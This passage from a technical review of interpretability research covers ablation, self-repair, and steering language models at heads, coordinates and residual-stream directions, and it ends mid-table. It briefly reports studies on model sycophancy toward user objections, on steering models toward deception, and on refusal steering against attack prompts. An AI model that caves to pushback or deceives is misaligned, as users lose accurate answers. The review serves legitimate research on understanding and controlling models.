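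Of the 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These are mostly single neurons, along with some directions within heads and MLP blocks, so the count does not describe whole components. A nonzero slope shows that a direction responds to the dose, but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of −1, 0 and +1 and used them to predict the responses at −½ and +½. The median error was 9 per cent of a direction's range of response, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Other smooth curves could also pass this test, because the new doses lay between the old ones. A quadratic curve predicted the responses better, though the curvature was small.

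The relationship is linear only for |λ| of at most 1. Beyond that, the response levels off, so the formula does not apply to the dose of −1.67 in the example.

The evidence on whole heads comes from the IOI circuit, where Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9, counting from zero). Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. Five of them were backup name movers, but the steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover, head 10.7. Much of the compensation may therefore come from a head suppressing the answer less. An eighth head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly linear once the experimenters also controlled head 10.7. Mean ablation was neutral on average for both name movers, but it put head 9.6 outside |λ| ≤ 1 in 40 per cent of pairs, and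 head 9.9 in 8 per cent.

This is good evidence that some self-repair, though not necessarily all of it, comes from a property the intact model already has. The experiments cover one type of judgement and one circuit, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components might be inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

### Ablating again after the first ablation

A component that another can replace is hard to find by ablating one component at a time. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) gives an example from Pythia-14M, in which two heads in the same layer attend to a word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. Early in training, ablating both heads damaged that layer's representations far more than ablating either alone. By the end of training, ablating just one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. Redundancy between two heads can therefore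 change as a model trains.

Testing every possible combination of heads is impractical. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, narrow the search by starting from a set of primary heads that the researcher already knows. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads removed, and score it by how much its effect has grown:

growth = size of effect without the primary heads − size of effect in the intact model

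The size of an effect is the squared change in the logits, with more weight given to changes that alter the model's probabilities. A head's score is how much its effect grows after the ablation, so a head that goes from 0.1 in the intact model to 0.9 scores 0.8 and is probably a backup. An important head whose effect is 0.9 both times scores zero.

In GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers, which served as the primary set, lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The growth score separated these eight from the other 133 candidates with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The average precision was 0.56, so the top of the ranking still contained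 some false positives.

Two controls make the result more convincing. Gong and colleagues looked for other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage and shifted the output by a similar amount. When they removed those sets, the method found the backups with an AUC of only 0.40, so it does not respond to just any disturbance. They also removed the name movers while fixing the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these eight could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, against 0.27 for random heads (with a wide spread), so the response of the selected heads evidently sustains the behaviour.

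The method needs a known primary set, and it finds only heads that compensate by having a larger effect. A negative name mover that offsets the loss by opposing the answer less has a smaller effect than before, so its growth score should be low. Head 10.7, which offset the loss most in the dose experiment, is the obvious example. The evidence is also weaker outside IOI. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but only five of them showed an improvement over adding the heads that ranked next on a standard measure of the same function. The score agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

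### What the selected heads can show

Even without self-repair, ablating a whole head cannot show which of its signals mattered. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry at least two signals, one identifying the repeated name and the other giving the position where it first appeared. Both make the name movers attend less to "John", and ablation removes both at once.

Patching whole heads can sometimes separate signals that ablation cannot, if the source sentence differs in only one of them. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. When the source had different names in the same positions, the figure was below 8 per cent. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore supply the position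 and not the name.

Different functions can also share heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal pushes a model toward particular impairments, and the sets for different impairments had many heads in common. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares two types of head and, to reduce this overlap, excludes the top 2 per cent of one type before ablating the top heads of the other. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it cannot separate two functions within a single head.

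The set of heads a researcher finds also depends on the selection criterion. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the number of Bs shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They looked for small sets of heads that did well on two tests, removal and recovery. For removal, they set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how much of the shift disappeared. For recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from strings with the other count and measured how closely the shift reappeared.

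| Order of the letters | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

A score of 1 is perfect. The behaviour seems to depend on a single head in one ordering, while in another, twelve heads account for only two-thirds of it. Selecting heads by scoring both tests together, rather than by sensitivity alone, improved recovery by 0.08 to 0.11 in three of the four orderings but reduced removal by 0.02 to 0.05. When Li and colleagues fixed the number of heads at eight and reused a set from one ordering in another, recovery ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A negative score means that patching moved the model further from the target response.

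The effect of the selected heads extended beyond the letter strings. Ablating eight heads chosen on similar strings with yes/no answers reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points when the model had to say which of two states had more written reports supporting it. Ablating random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy by 0.8 points.

High recovery shows that changing the selected heads is enough to change the response in an otherwise working model. It doesn't prove that those heads can produce the behaviour by themselves, because every other head and MLP block stays active during patching. Some of these may carry the same information, and others turn the patched outputs into an answer.

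A more demanding test is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues did this for attention heads, leaving the MLP blocks in place, and their circuit kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit could still be incomplete, because if either of two routes is enough, as in the earlier example of two heads that signal a plural, a circuit containing only one of them passes the test. They therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. Removing random sets of heads gave small discrepancies, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Comparing normal performance alone would also have favoured a less complete circuit. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative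 heads came closer to the model's normal performance than the full circuit did, but it diverged more when they removed whole classes of heads.

Agreement between two selected sets of heads can also be misleading. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs and compared the circuits of a normal model with those of one with mostly zero weights. The models' top ten heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. This means that much of the apparent agreement came from the tie-breaking rule.

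## Steering at selected heads or dimensions instead of the residual stream

Steering only requires a place where adding a vector changes the output, whereas an ablation is informative only if the model relies on the ablated component. Researchers disagree about the best place to steer. They can add a concept vector to the whole residual stream, the output of an MLP block, a few attention heads, or a few coordinates (single entries) of one head's activation. Several studies report that smaller units work better, but there are more of them to try, so a researcher also has more chances to find one that scores well by luck.

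### What each site changes

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so steering a block's output is closely related to steering the stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that adding a freely chosen fixed vector to an MLP block's output can have the same effect as adding it to the stream just after the block. The two sites differ when the edit depends on the input, because an edit computed from the MLP output alone cannot use anything else in the stream.

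A head's activation is a short vector, which an output matrix converts into a vector as wide as the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector to the activation therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream, but only one that the output matrix can produce. The head in the earlier three-dimensional example wrote (0.5, 1, 0). Suppose its activation has two coordinates, both equal to 1, and the output matrix turns the first into (0.5, 0, 0) and the second into (0, 1, 0). Raising both by 1 adds (0.5, 1, 0) to the stream, and raising only the second adds (0, 1, 0). No edit to this head's activation can directly change the stream's third entry.

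The table shows how this works in LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 coordinates per head.

| Site | What one can add to the stream | First block to receive the change | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | Any vector | Next layer's attention block | 32 |
| MLP output | Any vector | Next layer's attention block | 32 |
| One head | Any vector in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions | Same layer's MLP block | 1,024 |
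| One coordinate of a head | Multiples of one vector | Same layer's MLP block | 131,072 |

Later blocks can respond to a change to the residual stream in several ways. In an attention head, query and key vectors set how strongly one token attends to another, and value vectors carry information between tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that changing the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, whereas adding a vector to the queries isolates the effect on attention. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal vectors acted mainly through the values, the MLP blocks and the unembedding. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that a vector added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely bypassed that layer's attention block, and that a vector trained for the stream after the block worked equally well.

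### Steering the heads that decode a concept best

Head-level steering began with Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted LLaMA-7B to do better on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For every head, they trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent. They then took the heads with the highest accuracy and shifted each one's activation a at every generated token:

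a′ = a + ασθ

Here θ is a unit vector pointing from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, and α sets the strength. They searched over settings and chose 48 heads.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Li and colleagues compared several alternatives in LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength for each:

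| Edit | Score | Truthful answers | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| Selected heads, difference of averages | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 |
| Selected heads, probe direction | 34.8% | 36.3% | 2.21 |
| Selected heads, random direction | 31.2% | 32.3% | 2.19 |
| All heads | 35.4% | 37.1% | 2.19 |
| Selected coordinates from any head | 39.2% | 55.3% | 4.01 |

The method in the last row changes as many coordinates as the selected heads contain, but chooses each one by its weight in a single large probe. It gave the most truthful answers and did by far the most damage to ordinary text, so intervening on a finer unit does not necessarily do less damage. None of these comparisons includes an equal number of randomly chosen heads, so they do not show that probe accuracy is a good way to choose heads.

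Some recent methods still use probe accuracy to choose which heads to steer. *IDEEA* (2026) argues that steering a head whose probe performs at chance only adds noise. That is a good reason to avoid such heads, but it does not show that the head with the most accurate probe has the most influence on the output.

### Heads compared with MLP blocks and the residual stream

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared the sites directly. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and measured how often an initially correct answer became wrong. In Gemma, probes detected this sycophancy with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3 per cent in the MLP outputs. Steering along the probe directions gave a different ranking:

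| Edit | Gemma: correct answers lost | Llama: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP output, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP output, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models. In Llama, though, a random direction in the heads achieved about a third of the reduction, and the probe direction in the MLP output did no better than a random one. Steering four MLP layers also lowered the accuracy of Llama's first answers from 51.8 to 41.5 per cent and made some answers repetitive or incoherent. Steering the heads left first-answer accuracy roughly unchanged.

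Genadi and colleagues found that the selected heads attend mostly to the user's objection and the model's apology, and suggest that steering weakens this attention. But if steering adds the vector to a head's output, as inference-time intervention does, the head has already computed its attention weights. Steering could then reduce attention to the objection only in later layers.

The comparison may also be unfair to the larger units. It uses probe directions everywhere, although Li and colleagues had found the difference of averages more effective, at least in heads. The range of strengths tested also matters. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tried to make models refuse harmful requests more often, setting the strength relative to the size of the activation at each site. In Mistral-7B, steering the MLP output cut the success rate of attacks from 100 per cent to zero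 with fully coherent text, while the best coherent setting for the attention output only cut it to 85 per cent. Steering the residual stream also gave useful reductions, but at strengths below the smallest in the study's usual grid. The stream accumulates the outputs of many blocks and is usually much larger than any one of them, so the same relative strength makes a much larger change. That test used only 40 prompts per setting.

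### Decoding and control

A model may not use the information a probe can read from its activations, so *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes between weakly decodable, strongly decodable and steerable signals. A signal is weakly decodable if a probe works on new data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the probe still works after a change to the input that alters the property being probed. It is steerable if moving the activation along the probe's direction has the same effect as changing the input itself.

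*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found a wide gap between decoding and steering in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe separated two types of reasoning step perfectly (AUC 1.000), but steering along its direction to suppress tool use still left an average of 1.235 tool calls, compared with 0.235 when steering along the difference between average activations. Restricting the probe can narrow this gap. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* limited probes to the directions with the largest downstream effects, steering improved substantially, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

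Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, apply the same idea to choosing heads. They ask a model maths problems with an instruction to answer directly, then compute σ and θ for each head from problems it got right and wrong. Steering a head with α = 1 adds the vector δ = W_O σθ to the stream, where W_O is the head's output matrix. The head's score is

s = u·δ, with u = W_Uᵀ(p₊ − p₋)

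W_U is the unembedding matrix, and p₊ and p₋ are the frequencies with which each token begins correct and incorrect answers, respectively. A high score means that steering the head directly favours the opening tokens of correct answers. For example, let u = (1, 1, 0). Head A separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly but adds (0, 0, 2), so it scores 0. Head B separates them less well but adds (0.5, 0.5, 0), so it scores 1. COMPASS would therefore select B, even though a probe would select A.

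On the MATH-500 benchmark, steering the eight heads with the most accurate probes lowered accuracy from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8 to 30.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Steering eight heads chosen by COMPASS raised it to about 45 and 78 per cent respectively. The two methods also differ in depth, because COMPASS considers only heads in the last few layers. A better control is to steer eight random heads from those layers, which gave 41.1 per cent, compared with 45.0 for the selected heads, a difference of about 20 questions out of 500.

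The selected heads may control something simpler than correctness, such as whether the model writes out a derivation. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and the steered models wrote out a short derivation despite the instruction to answer directly. Forcing the first token to be "To" without steering would test how much of the gain comes from this opening.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found no such gain in a model that already writes out its working. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to solve an arithmetic puzzle by recording each step and backtracking from dead ends. By the end of the solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. But at best, steering heads corrected the model's answers to only 5 of 256 test problems and made its answers to 3 or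 4 others wrong. Steering gave no consistent benefit whether heads were selected at random or by how well they separated correct from incorrect solutions. Even vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely did not reliably help when the model generated new solutions. Perhaps steering toward correctness works mainly when the model has a better procedure available and isn't using it, though results from such a small model may not carry over to large ones.

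There are other ways to choose heads. *LocUS* (2026) selects heads whose outputs align with the unembedding vectors of relevant words, such as "awful" and "great" for sentiment. *REAL* (2025) learns a scaling factor for each head and treats large factors as a sign of relevance.

### Steering single coordinates

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that even a single head is too coarse a unit to steer. They tested a head in layer 27 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without steering, the model answered 70.5 per cent of the yes/no questions in the BoolQ dataset correctly. An existing method that edits whole heads raised this to 73.7 per cent. They then steered every fourth coordinate of the head on its own. Some lowered accuracy, but steering coordinate 84 alone raised it to 74.5 per cent. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, and adding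 two harmful ones reduced the gain.

Each coordinate controls one column of the output matrix, so it promotes its own set of tokens. On one question whose answer was "yes", coordinate 84 promoted "yes" and suppressed "no", while two others promoted wrong or irrelevant tokens. This explains why coordinates can have opposing effects. It also means a coordinate could raise accuracy just by correcting a general bias toward "no".

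The coordinates of a head in a standard attention block, like the axes of the residual stream, are no more special than other directions. It would therefore be useful to compare coordinate 84 with random directions in the same head.

The full method, AUSteer, selects coordinates by comparing pairs of good and bad answers, without steering each coordinate to test it. It counts how consistently a coordinate is higher (or lower) for the good answer and edits at most 100 of the most consistent coordinates. In Gemma-2-9B, the version for MLP blocks raised average accuracy on five tasks from 78.2 to 84.0 per cent, compared with 82.1 for the whole-head method and 79.1 for random coordinates. Because consistency measures decoding, this result suggests that decoding can be a useful guide in some settings. Although AUSteer edits few coordinates, the edits can be large. It changes each coordinate in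 proportion to its current value, and the best strength settings ranged from 8 to 100. At 100, the edit is at least 50 times the coordinate's value.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) chooses which coordinates of the residual stream to steer again at every generated token. A fixed filter first keeps the coordinates that reliably distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. A second filter models each coordinate's values as one bell curve for toxic text and another for non-toxic text, and allows steering only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. For example, if a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with equal spreads, the method steers it only when its value exceeds 1.

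They added these filters to DSAS, a method that adjusts the overall steering strength to the context. In Gemma-3-4B, 6.52 per cent of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52 per cent with DSAS, 2.06 with only the fixed filter, 1.26 with only the changing filter and 0.48 with both filters. In Qwen3-1.7B, the changing filter did better alone (1.86 per cent) than with the fixed one (2.32). Each method's rate is the lowest among the strengths that kept two measures of general ability within set limits, so the rates are probably somewhat too low for every method. The changing filter beat the fixed one in seven of eight comparisons, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from leaving coordinates alone when they already have suitable values.

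### How much of the gain comes from searching?

Suppose no candidate has any real effect, but each measured accuracy includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the best of 32 candidates will appear to gain about 2 points, the best of 1,024 about 3.2, and the best of 131,072 about 4.4.

Coordinate 84 was the best of 32. The standard error is about 0.8 points for an accuracy near 70 per cent on BoolQ's 3,270 test questions, so luck could explain the coordinate's 0.8-point advantage over the whole-head method, but not its 4.0-point advantage over the unsteered model. The evidence for AUSteer is stronger. When Feng and colleagues chose its settings on just 100 validation examples, average accuracy in Llama-2 was 61.0 per cent, compared with 61.3 after a full search and 59.5 for the whole-head method.

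The results for sycophancy were less stable. Genadi and colleagues reused their best settings on a different split of TruthfulQA, with a different model judging the answers. Accuracy after the user's objection rose by 9.7 points in Gemma, close to the original 11.0, but by only 3.6 in Llama, down from 12.1. The change of judge may explain part of the drop. (Genadi and colleagues label these accuracy figures as sycophancy rates in their table, but treat higher values as better in their discussion.)

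A fair test of whether smaller units are better needs three separate sets of examples. The researcher ranks candidates on the first, chooses the units, layers and strengths on the second, and measures the final result once on the third. The residual stream gets as many trials on the second set as the heads or coordinates do. If heads beat the residual stream by 3 points on the second set but by only 0.5 on the third, most of their apparent advantage came from the search. Dutta and colleagues used three such sets for COMPASS. They also kept the total size of the added vectors equal when comparing groups of layers, because the same strength α can change different heads by very different amounts.

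The final measurement should compare the selected units with random units that resemble them. *ObserverBench* (2026) did this for ablation. It ranked 784 heads by their attention to the relevant token, ablated the top 32 on a separate set of prompts and kept eight. It then tested those eight on 256 new prompts against control heads from the same layers, matched on properties such as output size but not on the effect of ablating them. Ablating the selected heads still had a much larger effect than ablating the controls.

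## Steering and ablating along one direction

The simplest unit for steering is a single direction in the residual stream. A researcher can compute it from a few hundred examples and apply it by adding it to the activations at one layer. How well it works depends partly on how the researcher estimates it and partly on whether the model represents the target concept along one direction.

### Why one direction might be enough

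The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Early evidence came from word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. In these embeddings, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has clear counterexamples, since some models represent the days of the week on a circle and some represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding that one concept in one model has no direction is little evidence about other concepts or models.

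How the concept is defined also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but reached 99 per cent when distinguishing "my piece" from "your piece". The network represents the board along directions, but not in the terms a person would try first.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024) defines the hypothesis precisely and links it to both probing and steering. It proves that the two fit together if one measures lengths and angles with a special inner product instead of the ordinary dot product. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, while most steering takes place in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that there is a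 family of linear representation hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

Steering needs a direction that does more than correlate with the concept. According to Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis posted online in February 2026, the direction should also be the same in every context, a larger coordinate along it should mean more of the concept, and moving along it should not change other concepts. Real directions satisfy these conditions only approximately.

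### Choosing the examples and the place

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from contrast pairs. To find a direction for short-sightedness, for example, a researcher takes a question that offers $10 now or $100 after a week and makes two copies, one ending with the letter of the impatient option and the other with the letter of the patient one. The researcher records the activation at that letter in each copy and subtracts one from the other, which cancels whatever the copies share. The letters don't cancel, so the impatient option has to be A in half of the questions and B in the rest.

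Other correlations are harder to spot. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. For statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated strongly (0.85) with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A direction computed from these statements alone might represent probability instead of truth. For negated statements, which say that a city is *not* in a country, the correlation was −0.63. Computing the direction from both kinds of statement makes it easier to separate truth from probability.

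Whole-state patching can then narrow down the layer and token position. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced single activations with ones from a prompt about Toronto. The answer moved toward "TRUE" when they patched at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or where the model had already computed its answer. They looked for the truth direction at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim but not yet computed an answer.

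A more direct way to choose a layer is to compute and test a vector at each one. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this on validation data in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The best layer varied little between behaviours.

### Computing the direction

As when steering heads, researchers can get a direction from the activations by taking the difference in means (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) or the weights of a linear probe. They can also use the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. It is computed without labels, so they then have to work out which end corresponds to the concept.

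A two-dimensional example shows how they can differ. Suppose activations average (2, 0) on texts with the concept and (0, 0) on texts without it. Within each group, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because longer texts raise both. The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate.

The second entry says nothing about the concept by itself, but it helps a probe to estimate the noise in the first. If the second entry is 1 above average, the first is probably about 0.8 too high, so a good probe subtracts 0.8 times the second entry. The general formula for this probe, known as the Fisher discriminant, is

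w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Here it gives (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) after scaling to length 1. The principal component leans the other way, toward the shared noise.

| Direction | Accuracy as a detector | Effect of adding a step of length 2 | Best accuracy left after projecting it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 84% | (+2, 0) | 50% |
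| Probe, (0.78, −0.62) | 95% | (+1.56, −1.25) | 68% |
| First principal component, (0.87, 0.48) | 75% | (+1.75, +0.97) | 80% |

The accuracies assume normally distributed noise and groups of equal size. The probe is the best detector, but part of any step along it goes into the second entry. If later layers read the concept from the first entry alone, the difference in means steers best. If they subtract the noise as the probe does, a step of length 2 along the probe raises their reading by 2, compared with 1.56 for the difference in means. We can't tell from the geometry of the activations which of these the later layers do, so we have to steer the model to find out.

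Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, note that the two directions coincide when the noise is equally large in every direction. Activations in real models are not like that. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the probe and the difference in means:

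w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives the probe and a very large one the difference in means. In the example, λ = 1 gives (0.93, −0.37).

The experiments used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with the steering strength adjusted so that every direction changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Detection worked best when λ was near the average variance within the groups, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best when λ was at least ten times larger. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the difference in means. Across ten depths in each model, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 cases.

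The difference in means isn't always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent better. But most of this gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from texts like the ones they steered, so it may reflect a mismatch between the texts used to compute the directions and the texts being steered.

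Other results also favour the difference in means as a default. In the tool-use experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, the difference in means had left far fewer tool calls than the probe. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* tried adjusting it for the variance of each coordinate, but this raised the average number of calls from 0.235 to 0.405. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* restricted probes to directions with large downstream effects, and these probes often did about as well as the difference in means, but not clearly better.

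### Setting the strength and testing

A steering vector must be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it damages the text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (later retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), found that as they increased the strength, the target trait became more pronounced and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The strength that brings out a trait most may therefore already harm the answer.

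Tan and colleagues tried seven multiples of the vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the logit difference between the answer that shows the behaviour and the other answer. They called the slope of the line through the average results "steerability". If the logit difference rises steadily from 1 to 4 as the multiple goes from −1.5 to 1.5, steerability is 1. Negative multiples are a useful check because subtracting a vector that represents the behaviour should reduce that behaviour.

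Tan and colleagues computed each vector on 40 per cent of the examples, used 10 per cent for validation and kept 50 per cent for the final test. Testing on held-out questions in the same format shows only that the vector works on similar inputs, so they also changed the prompts, adding instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. Reporting the result for each input is also important, since a good average can hide many inputs on which the vector shifts the behaviour the wrong way.

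### Adding and removing are separate findings

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and projecting it out tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the logit difference rises by 0.3 for every unit along d, so adding 10d raises it by 3. If ordinary inputs have a coordinate of only 0.5 along d, projecting d out lowers the logit difference by 0.15. The addition has a large effect because it moves the state far outside its normal range, so that effect is weak evidence of what the model does without the addition.

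Removing a direction can also work where adding it fails, if the behaviour needs a second signal. In the earlier example, two heads both had to signal a plural. The 2024 refusal study is the best-known case in which adding and removing a single direction both worked.

A direction that is good to add may be a poor one to remove. The last column of the table shows that the effect of removal depends on how the direction was estimated. Projecting out the difference in means makes the two group averages equal, so a linear probe can't detect the concept in this example. Projecting out a probe's direction leaves the averages 1.25 apart, so a second probe still can. The BERT study of grammatical number dealt with this by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction. Even then, later blocks may recover the concept from other token positions. Sadeghi and Becker tested steering but not ablation,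 so their results don't show which direction would be best to remove.

### How reliable are steering vectors?

Tan and colleagues' 2024 results dampened early optimism about steering. They tested 40 behaviours in two models, and steering barely changed many of them. For several behaviours, it had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some vectors also worked much better when the target answer was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B, even though the two labels were used equally often. Correcting the model's initial preference for a letter would not help, because the bias is in how strongly the model responds to steering.

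Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too, though less strongly on average. They transferred best between prompts that led the unsteered model to behave similarly. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model toward something it would not normally do. How easy a behaviour was to steer tended to be similar in both models, which suggests that it depends more on the behaviour or its dataset than on the model.

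*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs to compute each vector and 500 inputs to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. Braun's thesis reports that steering raised the logit difference for the six most steerable behaviours by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, depending on the format of the prompts used to compute the vectors. For the six least steerable, it reports that some formats lowered the logit difference and that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about half of the inputs.

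Steering worked better when the activation differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The lengths of the differences varied by a similar proportion for every behaviour, so Braun concludes that the main problem is variation in their direction.

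This is a correlation, and pairs can disagree because they also differ in irrelevant ways. Braun also found that linear classifiers fully separated the two groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer. That is weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours linearly, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of that size.

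Bas and Novak evaluated free-text responses instead of multiple-choice answers. They computed vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 rated the responses from 0 to 100. The table compares steering with telling the same model to adopt the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
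| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They suggest that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The explanation is plausible, but they steered only at layer 15, and another layer might work better for public figures. Steering also did far more damage than the trait scores reflect, with an average coherence of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

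In this study, the size of the difference between the positive and negative examples did not predict success (correlation −0.045). This is consistent with Braun's result, because a large difference can still be small compared with the spread within each group, and the average difference doesn't measure whether the pairs agree in direction.

### Which activations to use

The source of the activations can matter as much as the formula. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing, in 7- to 9-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They varied only the text and token positions that the activations came from. They counted a response as a success if it showed the target and was still readable.

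| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 47.6% | 33.3% |
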